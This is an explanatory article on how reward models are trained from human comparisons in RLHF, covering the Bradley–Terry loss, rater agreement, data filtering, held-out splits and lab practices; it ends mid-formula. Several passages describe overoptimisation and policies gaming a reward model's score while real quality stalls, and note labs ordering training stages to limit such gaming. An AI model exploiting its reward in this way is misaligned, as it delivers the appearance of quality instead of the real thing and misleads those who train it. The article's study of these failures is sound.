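# Reward models: training a scorer on human comparisons and checking that preferred answers score higher

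## What a reward model does and where its score is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, its score. The score should be higher for responses that people would find better. The prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and the response is the text the language model produces in return. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers use the score to train or steer a language model, they call that model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever picks the next action, which here is the next token.

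Most reward models are converted language models. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* describes the usual conversion. Developers add a small output layer that turns the network's last internal state into a single number, then train the network on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one that a person has marked as better (the chosen response) and the other (the rejected response). Here is an invented pair from a summarisation task.

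| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Summarise this post in one sentence: "My sister borrowed my car on Friday and brought it back with a dent. She says the dent was already there, but I have photos from Thursday and the door is fine in them. Should I ask her to pay?" |
| Chosen | My sister returned my car with a dent she denies making, and my photos from the day before show no dent; should I ask her to pay? |
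| Rejected | I borrowed my sister's car and it came back with a dent that she blames on me; should I pay for it? |

Both summaries read well, but the rejected one swaps the two people. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen summary 1.8 and the rejected one −0.4. The difference, 2.2, is the margin, and a positive margin means the scores rank the pair as the rater did.

A reward model's score for a single response means little by itself. Training on pairs fixes only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to both scores would change nothing. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a publicly available reward model over several sets of preference pairs in *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's account of how it trained a language model. Chosen responses averaged 9.60 and rejected ones 2.95 in the HelpSteer3 set, while the averages in HH-RLHF were −4.23 and −8.41. Chosen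 responses averaged higher than rejected ones in both sets, but these scores don't show that HelpSteer3's rejected responses are better than HH-RLHF's chosen ones.

### Why people compare and a network scores

Raters can compare two responses without a shared scale, whereas grading responses from 1 to 10 requires them all to apply the same scale consistently over hundreds of prompts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. They also tested whether the network learns better from comparisons, using a program that knew the true reward in place of the human. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the true reward totals, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard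 to fit. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. Comparisons are therefore useful more because raters can give them reliably than because networks generally learn better from them.

Comparing is also easier than demonstrating. Many people can tell which of two summaries is more faithful without being able to write a good one, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not produce it. But a comparison alone carries little information, since it does not show how much better the chosen response was or whether both were poor.

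Reinforcement learning needs a learned scorer because it uses judgements faster than people can supply them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a training run with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt, so 2,048 responses had to be evaluated for each update to the policy's weights. Christiano and colleagues considered direct human reward too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. When they used a learned scorer, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The scorer generalises to the rest, so nearly all the scores it gives in use are for responses that no person has compared.

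### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-N. The policy generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the system has to generate N responses to deliver one. The choice depends only on differences in score between responses to the same prompt, which training on pairs determines.

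Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used best-of-N to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. As N increased, the summaries chosen using ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a substantially lower rate of human preference, than those chosen using the reward models. Developers can also rank whole models by reward-model score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained their supervised model for 16 passes over the data and chose the final version by its reward-model score on prompts set aside for validation.

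The other use changes the policy itself. Ouyang and colleagues laid out the sequence that became the standard pipeline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write example responses, and developers fine-tune a language model to imitate them. People then rank responses sampled from the model, and developers train a reward model on the rankings. In the last stage the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, and training repeats this loop:

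1. Take a prompt from a large set. It needs no human answer.
2. Let the policy generate a response.
3. Score the response with the reward model.
4. Subtract a penalty for moving away from the model the policy started as.
5. Adjust the policy's weights so that responses with a high result become more probable.

The last two stages can alternate, with people comparing responses from the newest policy to train the next reward model. Written as a formula, the loop looks for the policy weights φ that maximise

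$$
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y)\;-\;\beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]
$$

Here x is a prompt from the set D, and y is a response that the policy generates for it. The policy π has weights φ, and π_φ(y | x) is the probability it gives to that response. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The reward model's score is r_θ(x, y), and its weights θ stay fixed during the loop. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over prompts and responses. The developers choose β, the weight of the penalty.

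If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen summary above, which scored 1.8, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the policy's reward is 1.5. The logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance, which measures how far the policy's choice of responses has moved from where it began.

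Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring, when it might otherwise collapse onto one kind of response. It also keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. The policy barely learns if β is too large, but too small a β can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

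### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The method took its present form in three steps over five years. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to their choices and trained agents on its output. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function. Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions, mostly prompts from OpenAI's customers, and had about 40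 contractors rank the outputs. The contractors preferred the resulting InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the policy had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than broader human values.

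### Scalar scorers in late 2026

Textbooks still teach this pipeline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, presents RLHF as collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising a policy under a KL constraint. But in laboratories' own reports, the scalar scorer (a reward model that outputs only a score) has a much smaller role than it had in 2022.

Programs that check answers now do much of the scoring that reward models used to do. If a mathematics problem has a known result, or code has to pass tests, the check itself can serve as the reward. Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air in eight stages and used a reward model only in the eighth. They ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward, and put the reward model last so that the policy would spend the least time optimising against it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also uses checkable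 rewards first and RLHF afterwards. That leaves learned rewards for work without an answer key, such as tone, concision or creative writing.

Some developers skip the scorer and train the policy directly on pairs. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, classes it as a one-stage alternative to fitting a reward model and then optimising against it. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) uses DPO in the first of its five stages after supervised training, although its labels there reflect whether an answer was correct, not which one raters preferred. DPO needs no separate reward model and much less sampling, but it learns from a fixed set of responses. Chang and colleagues did not use it because they wanted the signal to act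 on what their policy was currently writing.

The closest alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a conversation and two candidate responses, analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a version that compares every response with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the response is better. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek has dropped scalar reward models, which it associates with extensive human annotation, and uses the policy network itself as the judge, training it to answer and to judge together.

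Judges of this kind often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaces a single overall score with the mean of the scores on each rubric. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, and a judge scores the predictions on five criteria from 1 to 5. The developers combine the result with a program's right-or-wrong verdict in a nine-to-one ratio. They include the verdict to limit gaming of the judge.

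Rufus-Air is the clearest recent case of a laboratory still optimising against a scalar scorer, though the team used an existing one instead of training its own. The scorer was Skywork-Reward-V2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the team used it to make final responses concise, helpful and harmless. During that stage, the policy's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended prompts, rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, as judged by another language model. The team left out agentic prompts and prompts with complicated instructions because the scorer could not reliably assess whether a response met all the constraints. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, combines rules, generative judges and what it calls outcome reward models, but does not explain how it trains the outcome reward models. It describes them as efficient and low in variance but easier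 to game than the judges, whose verdicts vary more.

Whether the judges are better than scalar models depends on the test. Lambert puts them behind scalar models on reward-model evaluations. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also reports that scalar models dominate two public test sets, but warns that their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias. These rankings compare models that differ in size and training data. *RRC* (2026) avoids this problem by training one model of each kind from the same 3-billion-parameter base on the same pairs. The generative model ranked responses significantly better but brought only marginal gains when used as the source of reward in reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the tendency of a judge that reasons first to become nearly certain of its verdict, which makes its probabilities poor scores. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar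 Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the scalar model fitted its training data better than the generative one but generalised less well to unfamiliar data. NVIDIA chose a generative model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* for much the same reason, expecting better generalisation to reduce the risk of gaming.

Several of these laboratories no longer use a scalar scorer but still train on human comparisons. NVIDIA trained the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano partly on HelpSteer3 and on votes from a public chatbot arena, and its October 2026 recipe adds newly collected preference data. StepFun, which makes Step 3.5 Flash, also trains its judge on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one for scalar models.

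## Collecting comparisons and preparing the pairs

A laboratory that wants comparisons first needs prompts like those its users will write. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers write the first prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the GPT-3 of the time. Later they took prompts that customers had typed into a test page. They dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, kept at most 200 from any one user, and ended up with 33,000 training prompts for the reward model. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled two public collections of chatbot conversations by topic, complexity or language.

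*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the comparisons it released as HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a model without using a fixed list of prompts. At each turn, they saw two responses and picked the one to continue from. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons.

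### Instructions, strengths and ties

Raters need to know what "better" means, and projects differ in how much detail they give. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) told raters to put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to favor the higher criterion in any trade-off. They also told raters to search the internet when unsure of a fact, mark down padding, and choose the shorter response if two tied on everything else.

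Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead links. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful response, so a harmlessness scorer should rank the other response higher.

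Most projects record how strong the preference is as well as its direction. The two HelpSteer datasets use a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with an extra option for pairs in which neither response is valid. "Slightly better" covers minor differences and matters of taste, while "much better" suits pairs in which only one answer is correct. Wang and colleagues left zero off the scale to stop raters from staying neutral. Other projects allow ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them, offers "about the same" as the middle of five options.

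Researchers usually remove ties before training. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per comparison, and excludes the ties, about 26% of the judgements, from both training and evaluation. Even when raters must choose one response, averaging their scores can produce a tie. When Wang and colleagues averaged several raters' scores for HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the samples came out at zero, and they dropped those too. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest grade of preference along with the ties. The training data left after this filtering contains few close calls and no examples of two equally good responses.

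Raters can also rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains

$$
\binom{K}{2}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}
$$

pairs. If a rater ranks four summaries of the car post as A, B, C, D from best to worst, the pairs are A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D, with the first of each pair as the chosen response. Nine responses give 36 pairs. Reading nine responses takes far less work than judging 36 separate pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If the rater puts the best of the nine at the bottom by mistake, eight pairs come out wrong together. Training has to allow for this by keeping pairs from one prompt together in the loss.

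### How often raters agree

Two people who judge the same pair pick the same response about three times in four. The highest agreement rate here comes from *LegalRewardBench* (2026), where annotators followed a written rubric for legal answers.

| Source | Who judged the pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers who supplied none | 77.3% |
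| Bai and colleagues | A researcher and a crowdworker | about 63% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Two annotators with a rubric | about 80% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days apart | 68.0% |

Better recruiting doesn't obviously raise these agreement rates. Ouyang and colleagues screened their training labellers but not the second group, yet the second group agreed with each other more often. Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and never filtered them on their labels, which may partly explain the low agreement rate. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons behind that rate were a poor sample.

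The last row of the table is the most informative because it compares participants with themselves, so differences between people can't explain the disagreement. Participants picked the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The test had only ten participants and 75 comparisons, so the overall figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. The subject was also personal, and people may be more consistent when judging factual answers. Still, much of the disagreement between two raters may come from each rater's own inconsistency.

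*Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces some disagreements between raters to prompts with two valid readings, where each response answers a different one. Raters also differ over how much detail they want and when a model should refuse. These causes have little to do with carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record no preference at all, since people will answer questions on which they have no settled view. If that's right, a scale without a tie option collects more such answers. More careful labelling also won't resolve disagreements between groups that want different things.

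The order of the responses can also affect which one raters choose. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred response 2 in 41.6% of comparisons and response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether raters favoured the response they read last or whether stronger models had supplied response 2 more often. Randomising the order would have separated these two explanations.

### People or models as labellers

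AI labels are cheap and consistent. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) builds its pairs from the verdicts of language models. When the developers repeated the process with four different judges, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred answer and 1.2% reversed. The judges are more consistent than people, but those trained on similar text can share a mistake. Comparing AI labels with human judgments is more informative. In a check of 5% of the 1,331 pairs in *LegalRewardBench* (fewer than 70), annotators agreed with the automatic labels about as often as with each other.

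Wang and colleagues used only human annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference. They argued that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no more accurate than GPT-4, which picked the right response in 86.0% of the pairs in RewardBench, a public test set. They also objected that GPT-4 favours its own responses. They hired more than 6,400 annotators, asked for degrees for the science subset and work experience for the coding subset, and banned the use of language models.

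*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering by people with filtering by language models. The experiment started with a reward model trained on a small checked set and added new pairs. The average test score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered the new pairs, and by 2.3 when people did. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points.

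A second experiment varied what the human raters had to work with:

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The raters labelled a different subset of pairs in each condition, and those subsets had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart before any labelling. The gain from unaided human judgement is therefore too small to distinguish from the differences between subsets. People helped most when they could check facts and run code, partly with AI, so the results are little evidence that human labels are better than AI ones. The language models also date from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably do better on their own.

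### Whose responses, and how many labels

The main reason to collect comparisons on the policy's responses is that the scorer will have to judge them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes the usual failure, in which a reward model trained on other models' responses becomes less accurate as the policy changes during training. Bai and colleagues addressed this by giving crowdworkers newly trained policies about once a week, which added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons over five weeks.

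Some results seem to favour training on other models' responses, but they concern DPO, which uses no scorer. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a base model learned more from another model's higher-scoring responses than from its own, although instruction-tuned models did worse on such outside data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that a small model, Phi-2, got worse after training on its own responses. DPO pushes the policy towards the chosen response, so that response needs to be good. A reward model only has to rank responses, and it needs examples of the policy's typical mistakes as much as examples of excellent writing. Nobody building a public dataset can know which policy it will be used for, so HelpSteer3-Preference covers a range by taking responses from 17 models, with two different models in each pair.

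The evidence is mixed on whether to collect many cheap labels or fewer checked ones. Bai and colleagues hoped that collecting a large, varied dataset would be as good a use of effort as closely checking a smaller one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives this some support. Its developers had three annotators judge which responses were more engaging, then compared training on unanimous pairs with training on single, sometimes conflicting labels. The noisier labels still trained the reward models effectively, though the developers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for data gathered from the web, where adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their starting model at all. A plausible explanation is that different people's independent mistakes largely average out over a large dataset, while the systematic errors of a model that labelled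 a web dataset do not.

### What filtering removes and what it gains

For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded a pair if its three closest scores spanned more than two points. For example, if the scores were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be discarded. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. After they also removed pairs whose rounded average was zero, 7,118 remained.

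Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large differences more than small ones. It rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 at the end. But discarding scores that disagree raises the agreement among those that remain. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was measured after similar filtering, so it is a poor guide to how often two of its raters would have picked the same response.

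Filtering the data modestly improved the reward model's score on RewardBench. The model trained on the filtered pairs scored 93.7, compared with 92.7 when the widely spread pairs were put back and 92.3 when every rater's score was also used. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, so a one-point gap is weak evidence.

Skywork-Reward-V2 applied filtering on a much larger scale, cutting 40 million public pairs to 26 million in two stages:

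1. People verified a small set of pairs, and language models labelled more, with similar human-verified pairs as examples. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the result, found the verified pairs it got wrong, and fetched similar ones for the next round. Eight rounds gave about a million pairs.
2. The best reward model from those rounds went through the remaining millions. Where it agreed with the existing label, the pair could stay; where it disagreed, language models decided. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, served as a further check.

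Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in discarded pairs. Adding these reversed pairs to the training data raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score over seven test sets from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the labels would not have helped if the discarded pairs were merely close calls, so many of the original labels were probably wrong, at least by the standards of those test sets.

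*Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) looked for errors in HH-RLHF by having GPT-4 judge each of the dataset's 76,256 training pairs four times.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agreed with the label at least three times | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 preferred the rejected response at least three times | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4 split two against two | 2,368 | 3.1% |
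| The chosen response was toxic | 634 | 0.8% |
| Both responses were identical | 548 | 0.7% |
| One response was empty | 54 | 0.1% |

Pairs with identical responses are clearly errors, and empty responses teach a scorer almost nothing. The 27.5%, however, measures only how often GPT-4 disagreed with the crowdworkers. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with them even more often, on about 37% of a small sample. GPT-4 was also told to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the crowdworkers had judged one or the other. Its prompt always listed the chosen response first, so any bias towards one position would distort the count. Cleaning did seem to help, since two models trained with DPO on the cleaned data got higher scores from a separate reward model than the same models trained on the original data.

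### Splitting the data for checking

Before training, developers set aside some pairs to use only for checking the reward model. They should hold out each prompt with all its responses, because splitting by pair can put the same response in both the training and held-out sets. For example, a ranking of four summaries yields six pairs, and each summary appears in three of them. If some of those pairs are used for training and the rest for checking, the model is tested on some summaries it has already seen, which can inflate its measured accuracy.

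Suppose a developer holds out one of the six pairs at random and trains on the other five. If the held-out pair is A–C, the training data still contains A over B and B over C. A scorer that has only memorised these texts, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0, will rank A above C correctly without having learned anything it could apply to another prompt. The same happens with A–D and B–D. If the held-out pair is adjacent in the ranking, the scorer has to guess. For example, B and C both lost to A and both beat D, so the other five pairs don't show which of the two is better. On average, the scorer gets three pairs right and half of the other three, or 75%. On new prompts it would get 50%. For a ranking of K responses, the held-out accuracy from memorisation alone is 1 − 1/K, which is 89% with nine responses.

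Drawing 10% of all pairs at random, without regard to prompts, is hardly safer. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and if one is held out, the chance that the other five are also outside the training set is only 1 in 100,000.

All comparisons from one conversation have to go in the same set, either training or held-out. In data like HH-RLHF, each turn has only two responses, but the conversation continues from the one the crowdworker picked, so the prompt for the third turn contains the response chosen in the second. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split by user, since one user tends to send many versions of the same request.

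Near-duplicate prompts cause a milder leak. After publishing their results, Wang and colleagues learned that 42 of their prompts each shared seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt. Many of the matches were only stock openings, such as a request to act as a novelist. When they removed all 42 and retrained, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Checking for shared word runs also flags harmless prompts, but losing a few of them does little harm.

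Holding out some raters as well tests whether the scorer has learned more than the preferences of the people who labelled its training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The scorer predicted which answer a labeller preferred with 72.4% accuracy for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those left out. All five groups came from one team of contractors who shared instructions and a chat room for questions, so raters recruited elsewhere could well differ more.

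## The loss that turns comparisons into scores

A label records which of two responses a rater preferred, but it doesn't give either one a score. To get scores from labels, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Almost all use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

In this model every item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is i's share of their combined strength:

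$$
P(i \succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}
$$

A response with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A network's output can be negative, so developers take the exponential of the score as the strength, pᵢ = e^{rᵢ}. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^{rᵢ} gives

$$
P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)
$$

Here σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Elo chess ratings use the same curve in different units. A margin of 2.3 is equivalent to a gap of 400 Elo points, and both mean odds of ten to one.

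Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what has to be true of raters for this formula to hold. Each response has one fixed value. Each rater perceives that value with a personal bias added and picks the response that then looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choice rates match the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's older model, which has a very similar curve. The exact curve therefore matters far less than the assumption that every response has a single value, which raters perceive with noise.

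Bradley–Terry also needs far more comparisons per item than reward-model data contain. Sun and colleagues note that a public chatbot arena had ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, whereas a response in a preference dataset usually appears in one comparison. One comparison is little evidence of a response's quality, and there are none for responses the policy has yet to write. A reward model addresses this by computing the score from the text, so that what it learns from one pair carries over to others. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward varies smoothly enough with the text's features, score differences learned this way approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

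### From probability to loss

Training looks for the weights θ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probability of all the labels together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. The loss for one pair, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)=\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)
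$$

The two forms are equal, and both appear in the literature, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. Suppose a network scores two responses at 1.2 and 0.4.

| | Rater chose the response scoring 1.2 | Rater chose the response scoring 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Probability the network gives to the label | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Loss | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Weight in the gradient | 0.31 | 0.69 |

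A network that gives both responses the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, which is the value to expect at the start of training.

The last row comes from the gradient, which determines how each pair changes the weights:

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\bigr]
$$

A training step moves the weights against the gradient, which raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The size of the step depends on 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the network gives to the rejected answer. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and climbs towards 1 as the network ranks the pair more confidently the wrong way. A mislabelled pair that the network would otherwise rank correctly therefore produces a larger step than a correctly labelled one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this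 weighting implicit hard-example mining, but its description of the gradient as largest when the two scores are similar isn't quite right.

When raters disagree about a pair, the gradients from their opposing choices cancel at a finite margin. If 75% of them prefer the first response, the average gradient is zero where σ(Δ) = 0.75, at a margin of log 3, or 1.10. The average loss there is 0.56, the lowest any scorer can achieve on that pair. If the model holds, the margin is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first response. A trained scorer's probabilities may not match real choice rates, so calibration needs a separate check.

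### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on margins, so it leaves the level of the scores open, and any constant c(x) added to them can differ from prompt to prompt:

$$
\bigl[r(x,y_c)+c(x)\bigr]-\bigl[r(x,y_r)+c(x)\bigr]=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)
$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all of a prompt's responses does not change the loss, even if the constant differs between prompts. For example, a scorer that adds 5 to every reply to a recipe question and subtracts 5 from every summary has the same loss as one that does neither. These shifts also do not change which responses best-of-N picks or which policy maximises the penalised objective. They matter when someone compares scores for different prompts or sets a cut-off.

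*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with a fixed cut-off on the safety score. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score for prompts tagged as risky and for any response whose safety score, mapped to between 0 and 1, was below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, this cut-off caught 55% of the unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it caught were unsafe. Training with this loss doesn't ensure that one cut-off will work across prompts. The cut-off worked as well as it did because the same network scores every prompt and tends to treat similar texts similarly.

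Comparisons between responses to *different* prompts would fix the score levels of those prompts relative to each other. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical need to keep each comparison within one prompt. They also argue that such labels would be more accurate, since two responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two samples from one model for the same prompt. In their calculation, which assumes normally distributed quality, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly at one spread and 77.8% at twice that spread. But the calculation also assumes that quality has a common scale across prompts. A rater would have to decide whether a decent poem is better than a slightly wrong answer about tax, and it isn't clear what that judgment would mean.

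The loss can also leave the size of the margin open. When all labels for a pair agree, a larger margin always gives a smaller loss (0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10), so the best-fitting margin is infinite. This is normal in preference data, because most pairs have only one label. If a network ranks every training pair as labelled, doubling all its scores lowers the loss without changing any ranking. In practice, the size of the margins depends partly on when training stops.

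Developers have two main remedies, the first of which is a penalty on large scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds half of λ times the sum of all squared scores to the loss, where λ is a number the developer picks, and proves that the penalised loss has exactly one minimum. For a single pair with a unanimous label, the margin at that minimum is about 3.9 if λ is 0.01 and about 2.1 if λ is 0.1. The penalty makes the margin finite, but the margin's size then depends on the developer's choice of λ as well as the raters' agreement.

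The second remedy is centring. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a scorer for mathematical solutions with this loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\bigr)+\lambda\,\bigl(r(y_c)+r(y_r)\bigr)^2
$$

Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 add up to 1.6, so the second term is 2.56λ. Shifting them to 0.4 and −0.4 keeps the margin and removes the penalty. The term does not limit the margin, since 50 and −50 also add up to zero. It also pushes the midpoint of every pair to zero, whether both responses were excellent or both were poor. This does little harm in mathematics, where each pair has one sound solution and one with errors, and zero is a natural border between them. With two good poems, it would push the score of the less preferred one below zero.

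Some projects use both remedies. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores directly to comparisons between a coding agent's attempts at one task, penalises squared scores, and re-centres the scores after each iteration because only their relative values matter later. Meta instead whitened the scores after training, shifting and rescaling them to a standard average and spread, to make reinforcement learning more stable and to balance the scores against the KL penalty.

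### Preference strength, rankings and plain classification

The basic loss treats "much better" and "slightly better" alike. Meta's raters had four grades to choose from, and *Llama 2* uses them by subtracting a term m from the margin, larger for stronger preferences:

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)-m\bigr)
$$

Raising m from 0 to 1 for a pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 increases the loss from 0.37 to 0.80 and the gradient weight from 0.31 to 0.55, so training pushes the scores apart for longer. *Llama 2* reports that the term can improve the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differ. However, the difference between the two scores no longer equals the log odds of a choice. If 75% of raters prefer a response and m is 1 for every label, the loss is lowest at a difference of 1.78, while the log odds are 1.10.

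Meta dropped the term a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) suggests that the term alone brought only a minor improvement on pairs with strong preferences, because their scores were already far apart, though adding it to all pairs did help. On the strong pairs, it worked best with soft labels, which replace certainty with a target probability such as 90%. Soft labels also keep the optimal margin finite. With a 90% target, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, about 2.2.

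When raters rank several responses, the simplest approach is still to break the ranking into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt:

$$
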